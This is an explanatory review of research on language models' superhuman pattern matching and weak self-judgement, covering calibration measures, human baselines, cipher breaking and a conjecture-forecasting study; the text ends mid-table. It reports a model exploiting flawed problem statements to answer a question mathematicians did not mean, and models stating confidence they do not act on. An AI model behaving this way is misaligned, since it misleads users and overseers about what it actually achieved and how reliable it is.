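# Superhuman pattern matching and weak judgement in language models

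## What the claim says and how its parts are measured

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and continues it. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are language models with further training. A common claim about language models is that they are better than people at recalling facts and recognising patterns, but poor at judging their own output.

Codebreaking gives a current example of superhuman pattern matching. A coded wartime letter that Napoleon ordered in 1809 stayed unsolved for more than 200 years, until Carter Church solved it in six hours with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to The Straits Times' *‘Mixed feelings’: AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* (2026). *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of weak judgement in mathematics. Another OpenAI model picked 87 open conjectures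 and estimated its chance of settling each one. The estimates averaged 62%, but the model settled nine, or about 10%. Settling nine open conjectures is remarkable, but the model greatly overestimated how many it could settle.

People mean two different things by the claim. Some mean it as a description of how models work. Scientific American's *What we risk when we confuse AI and human intelligence* says that "where a human judges, a model correlates", meaning that the model completes a pattern and the output only resembles a judgement. But people may rely heavily on pattern matching too. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) argues that they use it for everyday questions of cause and effect, because these questions are open-ended and depend on details that an abstract model would leave out. The best language models in that analysis outperformed people. In *The unreasonable effectiveness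 of pattern matching*, Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas (2026) argue that pattern matching is a key ingredient of intelligence, not an alternative to it.

The claim can also be about how often a model's verdicts are right, regardless of its internal process, which experiments can test. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, similarly classifies what a system accomplishes rather than how it does so.

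### From predicting words to taking actions

Developers first train a model on next-word prediction. The model receives a stretch of text and gives a probability to every possible next word (strictly, to every token, which is a word or a piece of one). Training then adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the word that really came next gets a higher probability. After a vast amount of text, the result is a base model. Multiplying its probabilities word by word gives the probability of a whole answer:

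p(answer | question) = p(word 1 | question) × p(word 2 | question, word 1) × …

So a base model carries a kind of confidence from the start, in its numbers if not in its words.

Language models are trained to predict text, and doing this well requires a great deal of knowledge about how the parts of a text fit together. Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas took a sports story on the day it appeared, so no model could have trained on it, and replaced most of the content words with nonsense. One phrase became "he dwoiseed 88 plonges for 884 spelchs". Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly translated this as 88 receptions for 884 yards. The grammar and the two numbers were enough to identify American football. The same translation also named the wrong teams and turned seven years of "relative mediocrity" into steady growth, and these errors were written as fluently as the correct parts.

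Base models are bad at conversation. *Large language models have learned to use language* (2025) points out that researchers can find grammatical knowledge in base models' probabilities, yet the models seem unable to say whether a sentence is grammatical when asked directly. Developers therefore train them further. Much of this training is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, the answers are scored, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The score can come from people's preferences between answers or from an automatic check, such as whether a calculation is correct or a program passes its tests.

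Reinforcement learning has also made models better at reasoning, which they write out, sometimes at great length, before they answer. An agent is a model running in a loop. It takes an action, such as a web search or a test run, reads the result and picks the next action. Bad judgement does more damage in an agent. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, observe that confidence is the signal for whether an agent should act, ask the user or stop, and that an overconfident mistake carries over into later steps. For example, an agent that gets each step right 98% of the time, and notices none of its errors, completes 50 steps without a mistake only about 36% of the time.

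### Five abilities under one word

"Judgement" covers at least five abilities. Suppose a model adds 47 and 38 and gets 75, because it forgot to carry the one.

- Stating confidence is giving the probability that an answer is right. A model that does this well attaches a low number to 75 and higher numbers to the sums it got right.
- Checking a proposed answer is deciding whether an answer from somewhere else is correct. Someone hands the model "47 + 38 = 75", and it should reject it, perhaps by taking 38 from 75 and getting 37.
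- Reviewing one's own work is running that check on an answer the model itself has just given. The 75 now sits in the conversation with the model's own working behind it.
- Correcting is replacing 75 with 85. It includes leaving 85 alone when the first answer was right, which is easy to forget.
- Choosing where there is no answer key is picking well among options when nobody can look up the best one. If a child wrote the 75, should the teacher explain carrying again, bring out counting blocks, or set another sum?

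Burnell and colleagues draw some of the same distinctions. They classify confidence calibration and error monitoring as ways of keeping track of one's own thinking, and error correction as a way of controlling it. They also think existing tests cover this whole area poorly.

A model can have one of these abilities and lack another. For example, it might give the answer 75 a 20% chance of being right and submit it anyway. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) reports a similar case. The experiment raised the penalty for wrong answers on three sets of questions, from school arithmetic to expert-level exams. As the penalty grew, the models should have abstained on more of the questions they were unsure about. Their stated confidence stayed as informative as before, but they didn't use it to decide when to abstain.

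A model's skill at checking answers can also differ from its skill at reviewing its own. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that models with conversational training are more confident in an answer when the conversation presents it as their own than when the user supplies the same answer. Models may also be better or worse at checking answers than at producing them, a difference researchers call the generation-verification gap.

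Choices without an answer key are the hardest to score because researchers need a substitute for the key, usually expert opinion. In Evans (2026), *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, 6,749 scientists rated ideas that language models had derived from the scientists' own papers, and automated evaluators agreed with those ratings only weakly. But the scientists also favoured ideas that resembled their own, so some of the disagreement may reflect their bias. Occasionally, the outcome shows whether a choice was good. *GPT-6 Astra Breaks an Old Enigma Message* (Schneier, 2026) quotes an account in which Carter Leffer told the model only to see whether it could break any of a list of unbroken messages from the Enigma cipher machine. GPT-6 Astra picked one as the most promising and broke it. A single success doesn't establish how often models choose well, but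 it is evidence against an unqualified claim that they cannot choose.

### Ten answers, six of them right

To measure confidence, researchers need a confidence number for each answer and a mark of right or wrong. The number can come from the model's internal word probabilities, which users don't see, or from the confidence the model states when asked. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that a model may have well-calibrated word probabilities and badly calibrated statements, or the reverse.

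Suppose a model answers ten questions and gets six right. Two forecasters each give a probability that each answer is right. Forecaster A says 60% every time. Forecaster B says 95% for each of the six right answers and 85% for each of the four wrong ones. The usual measures disagree about who did better:

| Measure | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
|---|---|---|
| Average stated confidence | 60% | 91% |
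| Expected calibration error (0 is perfect) | 0 | 0.31 or 0.37 |
| AUROC (1 is perfect, 0.5 is guessing) | 0.5 | 1 |
| Brier score (0 is perfect) | 0.24 | 0.29 |

Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the success rate. When a forecaster is perfectly calibrated, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. Forecaster A is perfectly calibrated, while Forecaster B is overconfident by 31 percentage points.

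But A's forecasts don't help identify the four wrong answers. They lack discrimination, the degree to which confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, regardless of its overall level. The standard measure is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet that, when one right and one wrong answer are drawn at random, the right one has the higher confidence. AUROC is the fraction of these bets won, with a tie counting as half a win. Six right and four wrong answers make 24 pairs. Forecaster B wins the bet on all 24, and A ties on all of them.

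Expected calibration error, or ECE, measures calibration as a single number. Researchers sort the answers into bands by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and success rate in each band, and average the gaps, weighting each by the number of answers in its band. A's answers all fall in one band with no gap, so A's ECE is zero. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that anyone who always states the overall success rate gets an ECE of zero, despite giving right and wrong answers the same confidence. B's ECE depends on where the bands fall. A single band from 80% to 100% gives 0.31. For the same forecasts and outcomes, bands ten points wide put six answers in a band with a gap of 5 points and four in a band with a gap of 85, which gives 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.85 = 0.37. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense complain that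 researchers rarely justify their choice of bands.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0:

- A: (6 × 0.4² + 4 × 0.6²) / 10 = 0.24
- B: (6 × 0.05² + 4 × 0.85²) / 10 ≈ 0.29

Always saying 50% scores 0.25. So Forecaster B, whose numbers sort the answers perfectly, does worse than someone who shrugs at every question. This happens because the Brier score mixes several things. *EpiCaR* (2026) describes its standard breakdown into calibration, resolution and uncertainty, which works out as

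Brier score = miscalibration − resolution + uncertainty.

Uncertainty depends only on the success rate and is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 for both forecasters. Resolution is the credit for sorting answers into groups with different success rates. A's score is 0 − 0 + 0.24 = 0.24. B's score is 0.29 − 0.24 + 0.24 = 0.29, all of it from miscalibration, because B's perfect sorting cancels the uncertainty.

The Brier score, where lower is better, rewards honest forecasts. If an answer has a 60% chance of being right, a forecaster who states probability p has an expected score of 0.6(1 − p)² + 0.4p². This is lowest at p = 0.6, so exaggerating makes the expected score worse.

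B is more useful to someone with a hundred answers to sort, because anyone who has watched B for a while can learn to read 95% as "right" and 85% as "wrong". A's numbers can't be reinterpreted this way. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, however, consider AUROC less useful for deployment because it doesn't measure whether stated confidence matches accuracy. A user who sees a single answer marked "85% sure" will probably act on it, but B's 85% answers are always wrong. Both positions seem right, for different users. Developers seldom publish calibration figures. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked public reports on nine recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration figures in any of them.

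### What makes a comparison with people fair

A model can only be superhuman relative to some humans, so the comparison needs a human baseline. The baseline includes people's score on the same task, who they were, how long they had and what tools they could use, because these details can reverse the result.

In *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked people and 20 models 960 questions about images. When people saw each image for 80 milliseconds and the question only afterwards, they got 67% right, and 13 models beat them. When people read the question first and looked for as long as they liked, they got 81% right, and six models beat them. Time limits affect human scores this way, yet Kang and colleagues found that of 101 papers introducing tests of this kind, 52 reported no human score and only one stated a time limit.

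Human scores also depend on the equipment and the form of the question. For one test of small details in large images, the published human score is 99%. Participants in *HumanVQA* scored no higher than 61% on a sample of its questions, perhaps because a fixed-size screen with no zoom made some of the details impossible to see. On another subset, people scored 16 to 21 points lower with the original two to five answer options than with only two.

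The comparison also depends on which people are chosen. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, object that "human level" often means the level of whoever was easy to recruit. On GPQA Diamond, a set of doctoral-level science questions, specialists average about 70%. A model scoring 60% would be below them but presumably far above most adults. Romero and colleagues prefer to compare AI with the world's population, and on their scales AI ranks higher relative to people in knowledge than in its other abilities. However, they had to use language models to extrapolate from their samples. In trials with known totals, the extrapolations were off by 3 to 4 percentage points on one set of reasoning tests and by 12 to 16 on international school tests.

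Burnell and colleagues propose comparing models with a representative sample of adults who have at least an upper secondary education, which suits a question about general ability. If the question is whether a model can referee a mathematics paper, it should be compared with referees. In both cases, Burnell and colleagues want people and models to get the same tasks, instructions, response format and tools. If a model with web access outscores people without it on historical dates, the result is evidence that the model can search, but is weak evidence about its memory. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models in chemistry and biology, asks developers to state the number of participants, their qualifications, how testers recruited them, the time allowed, and any differences between the human and AI tests.

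Claims about poor judgement need a human baseline just as much, because people are overconfident too. Bittel's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* describes a study in which people and four language models estimated how well they would do at trivia, at predicting football games and Academy Awards, and at a picture-guessing game. Both groups tended to overestimate their performance. An overconfident model is a poor judge, but showing that it is a worse judge than a person requires human forecasts of the same items. Khaitan and colleagues report no forecasts by mathematicians for the 87 conjectures.

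## Recall and pattern recognition: where models exceed people

Pattern matching means recognising that something new has the same structure as things seen before, and filling in what usually goes with that structure. People do it when they identify an unfamiliar email as a scam. Memorised recall means reproducing a particular stored item, such as the next line of the Gettysburg Address. Multi-step reasoning means working through intermediate results, each depending on the last. To find the weekday 100 days after a Tuesday, for instance, you divide 100 by 7, get a remainder of 2 and count forward to Thursday.

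You can't tell from a right answer which of these produced it, and most real tasks mix them. Researchers can make recall unlikely by testing a model on material that appeared after its training data ended, but they can't easily separate the other two.

### Text with the words taken out

Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas, who had a model translate the nonsense-word sports story, also took a short passage about American law, replaced every content word with BLANK, and asked Gemini 3 Pro to restore it. For "BLANK BLANK has BLANK over any BLANK BLANK's BLANK", the model wrote that federal law has precedence over any state government's authority. In the original, federal law had priority over any particular state's law. The model's only clues were word order, small words such as "over" and "any", and endings such as -ed.

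The original passage went on to describe a dispute about labels on hearing aids, but the model wrote about cigarette packages instead. Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas have never seen a model recover the hearing aids, which suggests to them that models rebuild the passage instead of retrieving it. But the model probably recalled some of it. The passage comes from the supplement to a published paper, so it may have been in the training data, and the model correctly named Massachusetts where the input had only a BLANK.

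A Reddit post from a few days before the test is better evidence, because no model could have memorised it. A shopper in the Netherlands asked whether a kind of breakfast bacon was safe to eat raw. OpenAI's o3 turned the nonsense-word version into a question about whether the flavour enhancer MSG is safe to eat. It got the food and the country wrong but recovered the situation, in which someone buys an unfamiliar product in a grocery store, tastes it, then reads the label and finds conflicting advice. When the researchers restored only the word "Netherlands", o3 produced a question about Dutch smoked beef.

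Tools can spoil this kind of test. *The Gostak* is a text adventure game written in an invented language, and its fans have compiled dictionaries of it. Models with web access can look the words up. Models without web access fail completely unless they play the game first. After ten minutes of play, one model had worked out that "dape" is a valid command, though many of its other definitions were vague.

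Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas argue that a language is largely a stock of patterns, from fixed idioms to sentence templates, in reply to critics who say that language models merely match patterns and therefore aren't thinking. The form of "He dwushed a ghanc zawk" implies that a male character did something to an object, though the sentence could otherwise mean almost anything. Each surrounding sentence rules out more readings, even if it is nonsense too. Given a full paragraph of nonsense, a model translated the sentence as "He dragged a spare chair", where the original had "a second chair". People use the surrounding words to read a blurred word in much the same way.

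Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas also use examples of human thinking to argue that pattern matching is an ingredient of intelligence. Nearly all adults can define an even number, yet they often take numbers like 798 to be odd. They can define a triangle, yet they leave out the lopsided ones when picking triangles from a set of pictures. If only exact rule-following counted as thinking, a lot of everyday human thought would not qualify. Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas suggest that people reason rigorously with the help of aids such as mathematical notation, diagrams and language itself.

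This seems a good answer to the word "merely", though it doesn't settle how far pattern matching can go without such aids. The paper is weaker evidence that models exceed people, because it gives no human scores. Its view that people do worse than models on these texts is plausible but based only on an impression.

### Guessing the next word

Language models are trained to predict the next token, and researchers have measured how well people do the same task. In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) built a guessing game from ordinary web text. A player saw the start of a passage, guessed the next token, saw the right one, and guessed again. Sixty people, most of whom probably had no practice, made 18,530 guesses and got 29% right. GPT-3, a leading model at the time, got 56% on the same data. Even a model about 1,400 times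 smaller than GPT-3 beat every player.

The usual objections don't overturn the result, though one of them shrinks it:

- Memorised text: some of the test passages may have been in the models' training data. But three models that the researchers checked did about equally well on text they had trained on and text they had not (57.9% and 58.0% for the largest).
- Practice: seven people made more than 500 guesses each, which took roughly five hours. They still scored between 26% and 32%.
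- Odd tokens: some tokens are fragments of words, which people aren't used to guessing. Counting only whole words narrowed the gap considerably. This may be because fragments are unfair to people, or because the filter also removed rare names, which models know unusually well.

The game scored only the top guess for the next token, whereas models are trained to assign a probability to every possible token. Perplexity is the usual measure of how well they do this, and lower is better. A predictor that always splits its probability equally among eight tokens, one of them correct, has a perplexity of 8. Nobody can write down 50,000 probabilities for each word, so Shlegeris and colleagues asked people to compare two tokens at a time, the true next token and one from a small model.

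Such comparisons are enough, because the probability of the true token is 1 divided by the sum of every token's likelihood relative to it. Suppose the true word is "dog", and a player thinks "cat" is half as likely, "horse" a quarter as likely, and nothing else possible. The player's probability for "dog" is then

1 / (1 + 0.5 + 0.25) ≈ 0.57.

People did worse than small models on this measure too. However, some players found the scoring confusing, and Shlegeris and colleagues think that part of the human deficit came from poorly calibrated probabilities, a weakness also attributed to models, rather than from a poor sense of language.

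Models from 2021 and earlier could beat people at next-token prediction even though they wrote worse. A predictor has to weigh every possible continuation, including the dull and unlikely ones, while a writer needs only one that makes sense. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) cautions that the models' advantage may come from storing more general knowledge than a person can, and that a good next-token predictor may still be bad at planning.

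Models and people also seem to predict somewhat differently. *Why are language models less surprised than humans?* (2026) reviews evidence that people read a word more slowly when a model gives it a low probability. This holds for ordinary text in many languages. But when a sentence leads readers into a wrong interpretation, as "The horse raced past the barn fell" does, they slow down at the point of correction by more than any tested model's probabilities predict.

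### Predicting the results of experiments

In *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024) built a prediction test called BrainBench from summaries of studies published in the *Journal of Neuroscience* in 2023. They wrote a second version of each summary that changed the main finding, for example by turning an increase into a decrease or swapping the roles of two brain regions, but kept the background and methods the same. The task was to pick the real version, so guessing would score 50%.

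Fifteen models averaged 81.4% accuracy on 200 such pairs, while 171 neuroscience experts averaged 63.4%. The researchers counted the version with lower perplexity, meaning the text less surprising to the model, as the model's choice, so the models did not write answers.

The human experts were a fairly strong comparison group. They were mostly doctoral students, postdoctoral researchers and academic staff, and 31 of the original 202 participants failed the checks on expertise and engagement. Neuroscience is broad, so many experts presumably judged studies outside their own specialty. But even when their self-rated expertise on an item was in the top fifth, they were right only 66.2% of the time. A later analysis, *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, used 100 pairs written by GPT-4 because people came closer to the models on those,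 and the models were still clearly ahead.

Luo and colleagues also looked for signs of memorisation. When a model has memorised a text, it predicts the text easily even though ordinary software can't compress it much. Unlike the Gettysburg Address, the BrainBench items didn't show this pattern. Models did no better on studies from early 2023 than on later ones, although the earlier studies had had more time to leak into training data. A small model that the researchers trained from scratch on the neuroscience literature, without the test items, also beat the experts.

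The models might also have spotted the altered versions simply because the wording was a little unnatural. To check this, the researchers gave the models only the sentences with the results. Accuracy fell sharply, so the models must have been using the background and methods as well. This is pattern matching as defined above, since the model registers which findings usually go with which methods.

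Luo and colleagues also measured the models' confidence by the gap in perplexity between the two versions. When they sorted the items into 20 groups by the size of this gap, accuracy rose with confidence for every model, as it did for the experts. By the definitions used here, this is evidence of discrimination rather than calibration, the term Luo and colleagues use, because a gap in perplexity isn't a probability that can be compared with a success rate. This measure also comes from the models' internal numbers. Luo and colleagues warn that asking a model in conversation may give less reliable answers, and the versions of the models with conversational training did slightly worse at the task.

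BrainBench blurs the line between pattern matching and judgement. Most people would call deciding which of two reported findings is real a judgement, and models from 2023 or earlier did it better than neuroscientists by picking the text they scored as more predictable. Different items were also hard for people and for models. The correlation in item difficulty averaged only 0.15 between experts and a model, against 0.75 between two models. People and models working together can therefore catch some of each other's errors, but a second model is less useful as an independent check on the first.

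### Old ciphers

The ciphers solved in autumn 2026 are a more recent and more striking case, but the comparison with people is looser. The Straits Times reports that the 1809 letter Church solved in six hours had lain ignored in an online archive. Church explained that many ciphers sit unattended because historians have more important problems, so the letter went unsolved for 200 years mostly because it was neglected. Solving it without digital tools could have taken weeks. That still gives the model a large advantage, but the human time is an estimate, not a measurement.

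Nobody had published a full reading of the letter, so the model can't have memorised one. According to The News International's *AI decodes Napoleon's cipher after 217 years in 6 hours* (2026), Church gave the model a single blurry scan of a reproduction in a 1969 French Army journal. GPT-6 Astra both transcribed the symbols and broke the code, which are normally jobs for different specialists. *Solving Historical Ciphers with AI*, a study of older OpenAI models on encrypted postcards, also separates transcription from codebreaking.

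Satoshi Tomokiyo, who keeps an online list of unsolved ciphers, said in October that people using AI had also cracked most of the list since mid-September. He expects some of the rest to remain unsolved for years, because there is too little related material for AI to work with.

Breaking a cipher takes searching and testing as well as pattern matching. Schneier (2026), in *Claude Fable Solves a Historical Cipher*, attributes such successes to AI being good at tasks that involve a lot of both searching and testing. In a simple cipher, each symbol stands for one letter. A solver guesses that the most common symbol is E, fills it in everywhere, and looks for the beginnings of words. A wrong guess produces gibberish, so the solver can check guesses against the message itself, and each right guess makes the next one easier. A model can keep trying long after a person would get bored, and Church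 said that AI mostly brings this persistence.

Even so, Church spent some evenings checking the result and then asked Tomokiyo to verify it. Such checking matters most for short ciphers, where several readings may fit. Vals AI, a company that tests models, asked Claude Fable 5.1 to find and solve an unsolved cipher, avoiding any that could support many plausible answers. As encouragement, it also told the model to look online for its own strongest feats. The model chose a cipher attributed to a 1653 book and produced a solution in 44 minutes. Readers of Schneier's post soon questioned it. One linked to a claimed refutation, and another quoted an unsourced Wikipedia claim that the cipher isn't in the British Library's copy of the book. Neither comment settles whether the solution is correct, but the solution is weaker evidence than the Napoleonic letter.

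Sometimes the machine's advantage is mainly the amount of text it can process. The Straits Times also describes an AI system that transcribes 14,600 pages of medieval Latin from the archives of Notre-Dame and recognises 88% to 94% of the characters. A trained reader might well be more accurate, but the historian in charge says the same work by hand would take several decades.

### Easy questions, asked sixteen times

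Language models have helped settle famous open problems in mathematics, but the same generation of models gets questions wrong that people find easy. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) collects such questions. One shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those at the front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

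The researchers, who work at Google, wrote questions that needed no expertise and kept those that at least one of five models got wrong at least once in four tries. They wrote variants of each question with different names, layouts or details but the same logic, and these also had to cause a model to fail. Four people then tried each original question without a calculator or any other tool. If fewer than three of them solved it, the researchers dropped the whole family, meaning the question and its variants. After further checks, 136 families of four remained, or 544 prompts. Eighteen models answered every prompt six times, also without tools.

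The exam's two main measures look similar on paper but reward different things. The first, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k attempts is right, and it measures whether a model can do the task at all. The second, pass^k, is the chance that all k attempts are right, which measures whether a model can be relied on. If a model makes n attempts and c of them are right, then

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

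pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, and is zero when b is larger than a.

Suppose a model gets the mug question right five times out of six. There are 15 ways to choose four of the six attempts. All 15 include a right answer, so pass@4 is 100%. Only five leave out the wrong answer, so pass^4 is 5/15, or 33%. To score a family, Kelly and colleagues multiply the pass^4 scores of its four prompts, which gives the chance that all 16 attempts are right. If the model answered the other three prompts perfectly, its family score is 1 × 1 × 1 × 0.33 = 33%, even though 23 of its 24 answers were right.

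Selected results from the exam, each model at its highest tested level of reasoning:

| Model | Right on a single try | Right four times out of four on one prompt | Right on all 16 tries across a family |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

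The top five models got 96% to 98% on a single try and averaged 85.8% on the 16-try measure. All five had a family pass@4 of 100%, meaning each got at least one answer right in every family.

The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored almost the same on one try as on four, so it must get nearly every prompt either always right or always wrong. Calling it "inconsistent" can therefore mislead, because the word can suggest random answers. It failed about 2% of the prompts, scattered across different families. Asking it the same question again will rarely help, but rewording the question often will. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from prompts that a model failed every time and half from answers that varied between tries. Different models also tended to fail on the same prompt. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 got the same variant wrong, but few got the other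 three wrong.

People do less well on this exam than its name suggests. On the 136 original questions, individual people were right 90.8% of the time, below the top five models' single-try scores. Kelly and colleagues asked each person each question only once and never tested people on the variants, so there is no human figure for the 16-try measure. If a person made random errors at that rate, all 16 answers would be right only about 21% of the time. Human errors probably aren't random, but the exam provides no evidence that people are more consistent than the best models.

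The choice of questions also favours people. The researchers selected for questions that models had failed and dropped those that people found hard, so the scores don't measure error rates on everyday requests. But most of the 18 models came out after the questions were written, so the researchers had not picked questions to defeat them, and these models still fell short.

### What models get wrong when people don't

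Most of the remaining errors are visual. Kelly and colleagues had two models classify the wrong answers by cause. The models agreed in 84% of cases, and the first attributed 73% of the wrong answers to visual perception. The most common errors were misjudging a position, direction or path in an image, and miscounting. Many counts were off by one, often because one object partly hid another.

More reasoning does little to fix these errors. When Gemini 4 Carbon moved from low to high reasoning effort, its 16-try score on mathematical and symbolic tasks rose from 55.1% to 97.5%. On vision tasks it rose only from 66.8% to 69.9%. This makes sense if the model has misread the image, because further reasoning then starts from the wrong facts.

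On the full set of candidate questions, people did best on vision (84%) and worst on mathematical and symbolic tasks (76%), while models did best on the mathematical tasks (98%) and worst on vision (83%). The two sets of questions weren't identical, so only the order is comparable, but the same reversal appears in the finer categories. Logical deduction was hardest for people, but models almost always solved it. People found it easy to count objects and read text in images, and models did badly at both.

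Results from Kang and colleagues suggest that models rarely share visual blind spots on questions that weren't chosen to expose them. They drew their image questions at random from existing tests. Of 518 questions that people got right when they knew the question and had unlimited time, only two were missed by nine or more of the eleven stronger models. Individual models still missed many questions, but they missed different ones.

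Failures on the exam are mostly failures of perception and consistency rather than judgement. A model that counts five mugs where there are four has misread the picture. Its judgement would show in whether it gave the answer "five" a low confidence, or rejected that answer if someone else proposed it. A model that often misreads pictures could still have excellent judgement if it could identify the ones it couldn't read.

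Some errors fall closer to the border between pattern matching and judgement. In 8% of wrong answers, the model solved the familiar version of a puzzle and overlooked a changed detail, or accepted a false premise. Strong pattern matching leads to these errors because the strongest match is sometimes to a different question from the one asked. In 132 cases, 111 of them from the smallest models, a model made a mistake while carrying out a simple text procedure. In 42 of these cases, it worked out the right result step by step and then wrote down a different final answer, which even a brief review should have caught.

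The exam also provides a little evidence on whether models signalled doubt. Anthropic's models hedged or offered alternatives on 39% of the prompts they failed, Google's on 14% and OpenAI's on 7%. Hedging is useful only if it is more common in wrong answers than in right ones. Kelly and colleagues didn't label hedging in the right answers, so we can't tell whether the models were recognising their errors or hedging just as often when they were right.

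## Confidence: whether a model knows when it is right

Hedges are hard to score, so researchers usually use confidence numbers, which they can get in four main ways. Suppose someone asks a model for the longest river in France, and it answers "the Loire".

- Token probabilities: the researcher looks up the probability that the model gave to "Loire" as it wrote the answer, say 0.85. This needs no extra question, but many companies hide these numbers from users.
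- Stated confidence: the researcher asks how sure the model is, and it writes "90%". This works with any model.
- The probability of "true": the researcher shows the model the question with the answer "the Loire", asks whether the answer is true or false, and reads off the probability that the model gives to the word "true".
- Agreement among samples: the researcher asks the same question ten times, with some randomness in the model's choice of words, and groups the answers by meaning. If eight of the ten name the Loire, the confidence is 80%.

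These numbers can differ a lot for the same answer. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* compares stated confidence with token probabilities on 2,487 American medical exam questions. The models, which included GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, stated confidence above 80% whether they were right or wrong. Their token probabilities were also high, but they were above 80% significantly more often for right answers than for wrong ones.

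But token probabilities become much less informative when a model reasons in writing before it answers. If the reasoning ends with "so the answer is C", the model will almost certainly write C next, even if the reasoning was bad. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*. They still compared token probabilities with stated confidence on GPT-4o and two Llama models, and found that stated confidence was slightly better calibrated.

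Measuring confidence by agreement among samples takes many runs, and it fails when a model makes the same mistake every time. On Kelly and colleagues' exam of easy questions, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model failed on every try. If the model gave the same wrong answer each time, this method would give that answer the highest possible confidence.

Some researchers conclude that models can tell which problems they will get wrong, and others conclude that they can't. *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication* (2025) attributes part of this disagreement to the researchers' use of different methods, which measured different things.

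### Before and after conversational training

The early results were encouraging. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) found that Anthropic's larger models were well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions when the questions were in the right format. For open questions, the researchers had a model propose an answer and then measured the probability it assigned to that answer being true. This worked on a wide range of tasks, and it worked better when the model saw several of its own sampled answers before judging one.

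Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to predict the probability that they knew the answer to a question, before proposing one. This probability rose, as it should, when the prompt included a relevant document or a hint for a maths problem. The ability generalised only partly to new kinds of task, and the predictions there were poorly calibrated.

For a while, bigger models seemed likely to solve the problem. In *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023), 93% of the answers to which GPT-4 gave an average probability of 0.96 were right, compared with only 55% for GPT-3.5 at a similar probability.

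But OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, from the same year, showed that further training can undo good calibration. The base model's probabilities matched its success rate closely on multiple-choice exam questions. After the training that turned it into a chatbot, the match was clearly worse.

Later work supports this and narrows down which training harms calibration. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) measures a model's confidence by how much its sampled answers agree in meaning. By this measure, base models are well calibrated when they answer without written reasoning, even small ones with a billion parameters or fewer. The paper also compares three versions of Mistral 7B. The base version and a version trained to imitate example conversations were fairly well calibrated, but a version with additional training on which of two answers is preferred was badly calibrated. Unlike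 this kind of preference training, next-word prediction penalises wrong probabilities, as the Brier score does.

Developers can repair much of this damage. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) started with a preference-trained model whose expected calibration error was 0.195. Softening all its probabilities by one fixed factor reduced the error to 0.113, and further training aimed at calibration reduced it to 0.024. Training only for low calibration error produced a model that guessed at random, with 25% accuracy and a calibration error close to zero.

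Users can also correct a model's stated confidence without changing the model. They collect answers whose correctness is known, fit a curve from stated confidence to actual success rate, and use the curve to adjust the confidence the model states later. In *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (2026), this cut GPT-5-mini's calibration error from 0.329 to 0.031 on a dataset about humour in headlines. The curve corrects the level of confidence but can't make it better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones, so the Brier score only improved from 0.337 to 0.235, hardly better than the 0.25 from always stating 50%.

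### One hundred open conjectures

Khaitan and colleagues tested a model's forecasts of its own success in research mathematics. On August 12, 2026, ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra listed 100 conjectures in geometric analysis, which uses calculus to study curved shapes. Half were supposed to be little known and half moderately well known. The model was to include only conjectures it estimated it had at least a 50% chance of settling in one or two focused sessions, and it gave each a probability of success. Copies of the model then worked on all 100 until September 1, using web search, computation and other copies as reviewers.

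The researchers audited the list and removed 13 of the 100 problems. Eight had already been solved, two of them by the model while it was drawing up the list. The other five had faulty statements. In two of these, the statement left out a condition, and the model exploited the omission to find a correct answer to the question as written, but not to the one mathematicians had meant to ask.

The model settled nine of the remaining 87 problems, whereas its forecasts implied it would settle about 54. All nine solutions passed Lean, a proof assistant that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language. Some of the proofs assume known geometric facts because Lean's library doesn't contain them yet.

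| Forecast | Conjectures | Average forecast | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 2 (4.8%) |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 1 (5.3%) |
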